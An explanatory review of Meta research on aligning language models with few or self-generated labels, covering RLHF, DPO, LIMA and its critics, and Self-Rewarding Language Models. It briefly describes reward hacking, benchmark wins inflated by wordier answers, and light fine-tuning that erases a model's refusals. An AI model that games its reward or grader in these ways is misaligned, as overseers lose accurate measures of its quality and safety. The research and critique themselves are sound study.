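# Meta FAIR's research on aligning language models with little or self-generated feedback

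## How human feedback trains a language model, and what Meta's researchers tried to cut

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. They first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. They then train it to answer requests instead of just continuing the text, a stage researchers usually call alignment. Alignment has relied on people to write example answers for the model to imitate and to compare the answers it produces. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Meta published four papers on how much of this human work a developer can leave out.

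In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 chosen examples, without using comparisons between answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a model score its own answers and then trained it on the results. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step in which the model compares its own gradings. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained a judge of answers without human judgments of which answer is better.

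The four papers identify Meta differently in their bylines. LIMA lists "Meta AI" and three universities, Self-Rewarding lists "Meta" and New York University, and the other two list "Meta FAIR". FAIR, short for Fundamental AI Research, is Meta's basic research laboratory. Its name still appeared on papers in December 2025, when Weston and Foerster (2025) published *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* under the byline "FAIR at Meta". Jason Weston had also worked on Self-Rewarding and Self-Taught Evaluators. Meta's newest models carry a different name. Its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, from July 2026, credits that model to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, traces that lab to a phone call between Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. Dawn Song became Meta's vice president of AI research in June 2026, according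 to Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*.

### Example answers, rankings and a reward model

A freshly pretrained model makes a poor assistant because it has been trained to predict the next token of a web page, not to follow instructions. The best-known remedy comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked with about 40 contractors to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT in three steps.

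The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a pretrained model to imitate example answers to prompts. OpenAI's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote the answers and some of the prompts, and other prompts came from customers. Writing answers is the most demanding task for people, since each one must be complete and good. Zhou and colleagues, who wrote 200 of LIMA's training answers themselves, call the work "laborious".

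In the second step, people only compare answers. OpenAI showed contractors four to nine answers from its models for each of about 33,000 prompts and asked them to rank the answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 preference pairs, each containing a better (chosen) and a worse (rejected) answer to the same prompt. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as the answer's score. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

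Ranking responses takes less effort than writing them, but the labels are noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so for roughly one pair in four, a second contractor would have given the reward model the opposite label.

The third step needs prompts but no new labels. The model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the model close to the SFT model, because otherwise it could drift into text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, where the scores are unreliable. Exploiting such flaws in the reward model to raise the score, instead of giving better answers, is called reward hacking.

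The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it worked well enough to become the standard. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they also preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. RLHF typically used tens of thousands of labels in 2022, but Meta's own Llama 2 chat models later used more than a million, according to Yuan and colleagues.

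### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is awkward to run because it involves several networks at once and the model has to keep generating text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It keeps RLHF's goal of high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For any reward function, there is a formula for the model that best meets this goal. Rearranging the formula shows that an answer's reward is proportional to how much more likely that model makes the answer than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves a loss that a developer can compute directly from preference pairs.

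For one pair, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

loss = −log σ( β × ( log-ratio of chosen answer − log-ratio of rejected answer ) )

log-ratio of answer y to prompt x = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy of the starting model, and π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. The formula takes the log of the ratio of the chosen answer's current probability to its starting probability, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer, and multiplies the difference by β. It then applies the sigmoid and takes the negative log.

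At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 (it has become about 7.4 times as likely) and the rejected answer has −1 (it has become about 0.37 times as likely). The difference is 3. Multiplying it by β, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.1, gives 0.3. σ(0.3) is 0.574, so the loss is now 0.554.

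The loss drops only slightly despite the large change in probabilities because β is low. With β at 0.5, the same log-ratios would bring the loss down to 0.201, leaving much less to gain from moving further. The higher β is, the closer the model therefore stays to its starting point. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly also affect its training more than pairs it orders correctly.

DPO reduces computation and engineering work, but people still have to judge which answer in each pair is better. Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding both keep DPO and change where the pairs come from.

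### Why cut the human part

Cost is the first reason the papers give. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* calls human data "both costly and time-consuming" to acquire. Wang and colleagues add that hard tasks such as coding and mathematics need expert annotators, and that labels become outdated because the answers they compare came from older and weaker models than the one a developer now wants to train.

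The second reason is that relying on human feedback may limit how capable a model can become. Yuan and colleagues open by proposing that "superhuman agents" will need "superhuman feedback". They argue that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human ability, and that it cannot improve while the language model trains because its developers freeze it first. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* makes the same point about AI systems whose actions people would be unable to judge.

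Of these two reasons, the expense of labels is documented, but the ceiling is a conjecture. The four papers could not test it, because they used Llama models from 2023 and 2024 whose answers people could still grade. Any ceiling should be higher for feedback given as rankings than for feedback given as examples, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had already replaced some human labels with a model's. In *Constitutional AI*, they trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harmful answers. They wrote about ten principles in plain language, had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to them, and fine-tuned on the revisions. A model then picked the better of two answers according to one of the principles, and those choices became the preference pairs for harmlessness.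 People still supplied the pairs for helpfulness. Anthropic trained a reward model on both sets of pairs and ran reinforcement learning against it as usual. That reward model was separate from the assistant and stayed fixed. Yuan and colleagues set out to change this by using one model to both answer and score, so that the scoring can change with each round of training.

### A language model as judge

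The later Meta papers use LLM-as-a-Judge, a technique in which a language model is prompted to grade or compare answers in words, ending in a score or verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of it. The judge can pick the better of two answers or score a single answer, and in either case the prompt can include a correct solution for reference. GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people's verdicts matched each other.

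Zheng and colleagues also found several ways the judges failed. They generated two very similar answers to each question and asked each judge for a verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers. GPT-4 gave a consistent result in 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first. To test for length bias, the tendency to prefer longer text whatever its quality, they padded 23 answers with a rephrased copy of a list the answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 also accepted wrong solutions to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials, including a problem it could solve when asked directly. With a reference solution in the prompt, the errors fell to 3 in 20. The data were insufficient to determine whether judges favour their own writing.

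Asking twice, with the answers in swapped order, fixes most of the position problem. Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes better. The technique spread despite these flaws, and by the end of 2025 Weston and Foerster called it a standard building block for frontier models.

### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks supply most of the scores in the later Meta papers. In the first three, a language model does the grading.

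MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in their study of language models as judges, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories ranging from roleplay to mathematics. GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10.

AlpacaEval 2 tests a model on 805 prompts. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the model's answers with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the average probability the judge gives to the model's answer being better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). GPT-4 Turbo against itself therefore scores 50%. A developer could raise a model's leaderboard score by making its answers wordier. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its score fell to 22.9%, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, its score rose to 64.3%.

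Their length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, with separate terms for the model, the difference in length and the prompt's difficulty. It then sets the length term to zero to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. In the same experiment, the score now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, though some sensitivity to length remains. The correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

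Arena-Hard uses more difficult requests. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and kept 500. The judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 twice, swapping their order. Testing a model costs about $20, while building GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions written by human experts, cost more than $120,000.

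Researchers use these tests because of their price, but the tests pose a particular problem for the Meta papers. A model trained to score well with one language-model judge is then evaluated by another, and the two judges may share weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests the judges and reward models themselves. It gives them two answers to each prompt, one of them verifiably better, and counts how often they pick that one. Guessing would score 50%. The prompts cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and some of the rejected answers are polished but respond to a slightly different question. The top open model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0 overall but 76.8 on the harder chat. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers four answers to most prompts, with one correct, and leading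 models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the first version.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

All these benchmarks average over many prompts, so they measure alignment in the sense of following instructions well on the whole. Ouyang and colleagues admitted in 2022 that the definition of alignment had been "vague and confusing", and they used their contractors' preferences as the main measure. They also warned that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly contractors and researchers, which are narrower than human values. The Meta papers mostly use "alignment" in this practical sense.

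Safety researchers often mean something stricter, that a model behaves safely on every input, including rare ones and ones an attacker designs. A good average score is weak evidence of this. If a model does something dangerous once in ten thousand requests, a test of 805 typical prompts will most likely miss it, and even if the test caught it, one failure would barely change the score.

LIMA shows that a model can give answers people like without being reliably safe. Human raters liked its answers as much as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of comparisons, a striking result in 2023 for a model trained on 1,000 examples. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate the safety of their self-rewarding models and listed this as future work.

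## Fine-tuning on 1,000 chosen examples: LIMA

LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", has the simplest procedure of the four papers. Zhou and colleagues, who presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 example answers and did no further training. They wanted to find out how much of an assistant's ability comes from pretraining and how much from the training that follows.

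LIMA proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a pretrained model can continue a text in any style found on the web, such as a forum quarrel or a list of exam questions, and fine-tuning teaches it to use the style of a helpful assistant.

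Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is largely about style, a developer could "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model "with a rather small set of examples". Their experiment tests this conclusion directly, but it tests the hypothesis about style only indirectly. They did not define "sufficiently", which later caused problems.

### The recipe

Three-quarters of the examples came from websites. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400, half from science and technology sites and half from sites on other subjects, such as cooking and travel. Another 200 were wikiHow articles, with the title as the prompt and the article as the answer. These articles are long, so they make up almost half of the training text. The remaining 150 were creative writing from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Zhou and colleagues picked these by hand, because popular Reddit answers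 tend to be jokes.

The researchers filtered Stack Exchange automatically. They took the highest-scoring questions whose title made sense on its own, and kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers written in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. They removed links and images but kept lists and code blocks.

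Of the other 250 examples, the researchers wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but uniform answers. In many of the answers they wrote, they acknowledged the question before addressing it, a pattern that improved the model in early trials.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter model of 2023, for 15 passes over the 1,000 examples. Developers often decide when to stop training by watching perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. Rising perplexity usually means the model has begun to memorise its examples. Here perplexity rose while the answers got better, so the method also needed some human judgement. The researchers chose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

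### What the raters preferred

Zhou and colleagues' main test used 300 new prompts, 230 of their own and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and judged whether either was significantly better. LIMA's answer was equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The other models' answers all date from April 2023.

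The fifth model, Alpaca 65B, gives the cleanest comparison because Zhou and colleagues trained it from the same LLaMa model as LIMA, using 52,000 examples from a dataset whose makers had favoured quantity over quality. Raters preferred LIMA about twice as often as Alpaca, which is good evidence that a small dataset chosen carefully can beat a much larger one that wasn't. They also preferred LIMA to DaVinci003, which Zhou and colleagues found striking because DaVinci003 was trained with RLHF. But DaVinci003 started from a different pretrained model, so the result cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of pretraining. To do that, they would have had to train LLaMa 65B with RLHF as well.

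The test prompts also resembled the training data. One group of authors wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts, but the groups had been in contact and shared some ideas about what to ask. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 answers closely, and 43 of the prompts had a training example in a related format. They rated half of the 50 answers as excellent and six as failures. On 20 prompts with no related example, they rated 45% of answers as excellent and 20% as failures, which suggests that LIMA generalised, though the sample is small.

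### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out what made the small dataset work, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMa models on different data and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, the varied Stack Exchange questions gave better results than wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something, though the researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways. Removing the quality filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the score by about half a point. The score stayed flat even with 16 times as many filtered examples.

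The grading instructions weaken this last result. To earn a 6, an answer needed headings, bullet points, numbered lists or something similar, and none of the six levels mentions correctness. The flat score is consistent with the idea that a model learns style quickly, but the extra examples could also have improved the model's reasoning without raising its score.

Small additions helped where the original data had a gap. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and in ten live chats it failed 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and repeated the fine-tuning from the start. The new version failed one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Similarly, adding six examples with demanding layouts enabled the model to write a structured marketing plan, although it had never trained on one. A few dozen examples seem far too few to teach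 conversation from nothing, so these results are some of the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis.

LIMA did not learn to refuse harmful requests as easily. The training set included 13 toxic or malicious prompts with answers that declined, at least in part, and explained why. On the sensitive test prompts, LIMA gave unsafe answers mostly when the user only implied harmful intent. For example, it refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog, it recommended a drug and explained the dosage.

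### The LessWrong critique

The sharpest response came from LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about catastrophic risks from AI. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* (2023) calls the paper "straightforwardly misleading". The post is apparently by Cleo Nardo, since *All of Cleo Nardo's Comments + Replies*, a page on the related Alignment Forum, contains its first objection almost word for word. The post's author had hoped the hypothesis was true, because a developer might then build a safe and competent question-answering system by fine-tuning on safe and competent answers, or an automated alignment researcher by fine-tuning on alignment research.

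One objection is that "equal or better" counts every tie in LIMA's favour, though a tie only meant that the rater found neither answer *significantly* better. Against Claude, LIMA won 24% of comparisons, tied 22% and lost 54%. The 46% in the paper is the wins plus the ties. Counted the same way, Claude was equal or better in 76%.

The post estimates what would have happened if raters had been forced to choose. Let X be the strength of a rater's preference for Claude's answer, and assume that it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. The rater picks Claude if X is above some threshold ε, picks LIMA if X is below −ε, and calls a tie in between. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the two observed win rates give two equations:

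Φ(−ε − μ) = 0.24, so μ + ε = 0.706

Φ(μ − ε) = 0.54, so μ − ε = 0.100

Adding them gives 2μ = 0.806, so μ is 0.403 and ε is 0.303. A rater who could not declare a tie would pick LIMA whenever X was below 0, which has probability Φ(−0.403), or about 34%. Assuming a normal distribution has little effect on this estimate, since splitting the ties evenly gives 35%.

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA equal or better | LIMA preferred, ties split by the model |
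| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 29% |

After the correction, LIMA is still ahead of Alpaca and narrowly ahead of DaVinci003. But the correction weakens the paper's claim that 1,000 examples were enough "to compete with the state of the art", because raters who had a preference chose GPT-4 about three times as often as LIMA.

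Another objection in the LessWrong critique is that Zhou and colleagues gave the 30 safety prompts only to LIMA. Without scores for GPT-4, Claude and Bard, nobody can tell whether LIMA's 80% rate of safe answers was good or bad for 2023. They also wrote most of the prompts themselves, and people are poor at finding flaws in their own systems. They ran no standard benchmarks, such as MMLU for general knowledge or TruthfulQA for common falsehoods. These complaints are fair, and the missing safety comparison would have been easy to run.

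The post is less convincing when it says that RLHF was designed for safety and consistency rather than to raise users' preferences, because those preferences were InstructGPT's main measure of success. But it is right that a preference study could favour a chatbot that abuses its users 10% of the time.

One commenter thought human evaluation was generally better than benchmarks, because benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data. The same commenter noted that GPT-4 was the best model available at the time, so any real competition with it was impressive. Another pointed out that MMLU measures capability, which alignment training does little to improve. A third objected to the argument that fine-tuning cannot ensure safe answers, because the hypothesis was not about ensuring anything. The author replied that the criticism was aimed at the corollary, and that a few examples would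 not be sufficient if the model could still turn harmful. But the author conceded that Zhou and colleagues might have meant a much lower standard by "sufficiently", such as safe answers 80% of the time.

### How much of alignment is style?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) later tested the hypothesis more directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They compared Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with the pretrained model it was built from. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the pretrained model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The pretrained model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2%. Most of the larger disagreements were over words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which organise an answer or begin a refusal.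 The two models mostly agreed on the words that carried facts.

This supports the part of the hypothesis about formats. However, the pretrained model was always continuing an answer that the chat model had begun, so it benefited from the chat model's earlier choices. A few changed tokens can make a large difference in behaviour, because one early word can determine whether the rest is a refusal or a set of instructions.

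Lin and colleagues then tried to get the style without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three carefully styled example answers before the user's question. On their own test set, the pretrained Llama 2 70B with this prompt outperformed Meta's RLHF-trained version of the same model. This is stronger evidence for the corollary than LIMA's win over DaVinci003, because both models had the same pretraining and URIAL used only three examples instead of 1,000.

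Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of the gain from alignment comes from restyling. They froze all of a pretrained Llama 2 except its last layer, which they trained to imitate the chat version's predictions. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, so retraining it could change which words the model produced but not how it processed the question.

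The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 66% of a set of harmful requests. Restyling reduced this to zero, matching the chat version. It also recovered about four-fifths of the chat versions' gains in truthfulness, but only 58% of their gains on school mathematics. In one problem about the cost of pastries, the restyled model set out the steps like the chat model and multiplied correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

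Chen and colleagues also supplied some of the safety data that the LessWrong critique had asked for. After fine-tuning on LIMA's examples, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers 84% of the time, more often than before. With URIAL's prompt instead of fine-tuning, it did so 7% of the time. It seems that a few examples can make a model refuse blatantly harmful requests, but that LIMA's 1,000, which included only 13 refusals, were poorly suited to teaching this.

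A little further training can undo what a model learns this easily. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the safe chat model on a small dataset with no harmful content, which earlier researchers had designed to change the assistant's identity. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 96%, and adding their restyling layer brought it back down to 8%. The hypothesis may therefore be close to the truth for safety, which is bad news for anyone who wants refusals to survive further training. The test requests were also direct, so a model that refuses them may still answer disguised ones.

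### Reasoning

The first part of the hypothesis, that capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, has held up less well. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports fine-tuning experiments on tasks such as mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Improvements in style and format stopped after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. But accuracy kept rising with more data, following a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples multiplied performance by roughly the same factor. The models' reasoning improved, and fine-tuning could also help them use facts from after their pretraining. This difference between style and accuracy may explain LIMA's flat scores, since ChatGPT was grading presentation, while these experiments measured correct answers.

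Style can also contribute to reasoning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated the token comparison between a reasoning model, which is trained to write out long chains of working before it answers, and much smaller models without this training. The rate of disagreement fell to about 20% early in the answer, then rose to around 30% and stayed there, whereas ordinary chat models and their pretrained versions agree more as an answer goes on. A small model with reasoning training agreed with the large reasoning model throughout, so size does not explain the gap.

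They concluded that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions. Yet the words on which the models differed were mostly cues such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences. When the reasoning model wrote only the openings of sentences and a weaker model finished them, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the reasoning model's performance on four hard benchmarks. "Wait" is a stylistic token, but it can also prompt a model to check its work, so format and capability are less clearly separate than the hypothesis requires.

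Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since become another way to improve reasoning after pretraining. In experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that minimal SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer, and that reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. This fits LIMA's account that a small set of examples teaches form, but is hard to reconcile with the claim that training after pretraining does little else, unless the reinforcement learning only brought out an ability the model already had.

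### A version that researchers can measure

Whether training adds a capability or brings one out depends on what "capability" means, and Zhou and colleagues had not defined it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a quantity:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model weights θ

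The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or extra weights it uses, but not the pretrained model itself. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit, so the team searched for short ones using prompts, small training sets and small sets of added weights.

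Pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but a program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also cite small reasoning datasets from 2025, including LIMO and s1, as evidence that a pretrained model needs few examples to adapt. These results support the corollary even for reasoning. They are compatible with the 2024 power law, because a small dataset can bring a model close to a good score while the last few points take far more data. The new definition allows for this by fixing the target score δ in advance.

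The same experiments give less support to the words "almost entirely". With the pretrained SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, the best score from any program was 58.4% on GSM8K, and reaching its plateau took about 6.2 gigabytes. With the version its developers had already post-trained, the best score was 82.8%. Some of that difference may come from the post-training data, which included GSM8K's training problems.

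Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose not to specify how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial, so their version of the hypothesis is harder to refute than LIMA's. It also leaves out the claim about formats, since a 545-byte program could prompt a model to reason step by step as easily as to adopt a polite tone.

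## Letting a model score its own answers: Self-Rewarding Language Models

LIMA was fine-tuned only to imitate example answers. In a January 2024 paper, Yuan and colleagues also trained their model on preference pairs, but had the model itself decide which answer was better. They started with Llama 2 70B, the largest Llama 2 model, and a few thousand human-made examples.

### The loop

The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 English prompts and their top-ranked answers to teach the model to answer, and made another 1,630 examples to teach it to grade. Open Assistant has several ranked answers to many prompts but no scores or written reasons, so the researchers had a model trained on the 3,200 answers write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each ranked answer. They kept these gradings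 only if the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also dropped some gradings that gave a 4, because the model gave that score so often.

The first round is ordinary SFT on both sets of examples. Every later round works as follows:

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's RLHF-trained version, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples. A filter removes near-duplicates.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
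3. The same model grades each answer three times, and the researchers average the three scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair. If those averages are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

Suppose the model grades its four answers to one prompt like this:

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Use |
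| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | Chosen |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | None |
| C | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | None |
| D | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | Rejected |

DPO then makes A more likely relative to D. It doesn't use the size of the gap between their scores, so this pair counts the same as one with averages of 5.00 and 1.00. Averaging reduces the noise in the scores, but much remains. If one of D's 3s had been a 4, C and D would have tied for last.

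The second round produced 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 new prompts, and the third produced 6,942 from about 15,000. More than half of the third-round prompts therefore produced no pair, possibly because the scores moved closer together as the answers improved.

### The rubric

The grading prompt has the model score an answer by adding up to five points. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering the question's basic elements usefully. The fourth point requires a comprehensive, well-organised answer that clearly comes from an AI assistant. The fifth is for an expert answer that suits the user perfectly and has nothing extraneous. The model justifies its total in up to 100 words and then states it.

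This wording made a large difference. Yuan and colleagues also tried a scale from an earlier paper, in which the judge picks one of five described levels instead of adding up points. With the additive rubric, the SFT baseline (the model trained only on the 3,200 answers) put two answers to the same prompt in the same order as people had 65.1% of the time. With the five-level scale, it did so 26.6% of the time, and its scores correlated slightly negatively with the human rankings. Yuan and colleagues think the additive rubric helps because the model can break the judgement into smaller questions.

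None of the rubric's five points depends on whether the answer is true, and the scale ChatGPT used in LIMA's experiments has the same gap. None mentions harm either, so a thorough, well-organised answer to a dangerous request could earn full marks. In the version for the ICML machine learning conference, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward was "not explicitly constrained by safety-related criteria".

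### Why pairs helped when good answers did not

Yuan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, without pairs. They took 11,254 answers that the model had scored a perfect 5, added them to the SFT data and trained on the mixture. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%, so the extra answers made no difference.

The likely reason is that the model could already write those answers, so imitating them taught it little. A preference pair also contains a worse attempt by the same model, and DPO trains on the difference between the two. This helps if the judge is right about what makes one answer better, but if the judge tends to prefer longer answers, the model also learns to write longer ones.

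### Results over three rounds

| | SFT baseline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Wins and losses against the SFT baseline | – | 30.5%, 30.9% | 49.2%, 14.5% | 62.5%, 9.8% |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
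| Agreement with human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The first round used only seed data, so any effect of self-training would appear after it. From round 1 to round 3, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 doubled. The third-round model scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 2 (17.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-4 from June 2023 (15.8%). It also beat Llama 2-Chat 70B (13.9%), which is the most informative comparison because Meta had trained that model from the same pretrained Llama 2 with more than a million human annotations.

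Yuan and colleagues later ran a fourth round, which reached 22.97%. The three rounds of self-training added 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that the improvement would probably level off.

The model improved little at mathematics. Its MT-Bench score for maths, code and reasoning rose by about a third of a point out of 10, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.6 points during self-training. Scores on seven of nine standard benchmarks also fell between the first and third rounds, mostly by two to six points, though Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained. Some of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests scored from the model's probabilities rather than from written answers, so they measure something quite different from what the training rewards. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the seed prompts contained too little reasoning, and that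 their training "mainly allows the models to better utilize their existing knowledge". The second suggestion is close to LIMA's claim about alignment in general.

The paper's more ambitious claim is that the model also becomes a better judge, so each round provides better training data for the next. Agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 81.7%, but 13.6 of those 16.6 points came in the first round, from the examples filtered by human rankings. Self-training added only 3.0 points, some of which could be chance because the test set had just 541 examples.

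Another experiment shows how much the loop depended on those human rankings. When Yuan and colleagues ran it again without the 1,630 judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4s. This left only 541 usable pairs in one round and 429 in the next. The models still improved on the baseline, but fell far behind those trained with the judging examples.

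### Length, graders and outside help

The win rates are hard to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length and the AlpacaEval 2 scores above are not corrected for length. Answers grew by 460 characters in the second round and by 1,000 in the third, while the gain in win rate was slightly smaller in the third. Yuan and colleagues say that length may have contributed to the results, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* later added a length correction to the loop.

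A later experiment suggests that length could explain much of the improvement. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-corrected win rate started at 23.5%, peaked at 26.7% and ended at 24.0%. Llama 2 70B may well have been a better judge, so the same may not be true of Meta's result, but an uncorrected win rate is not enough to show that the loop works.

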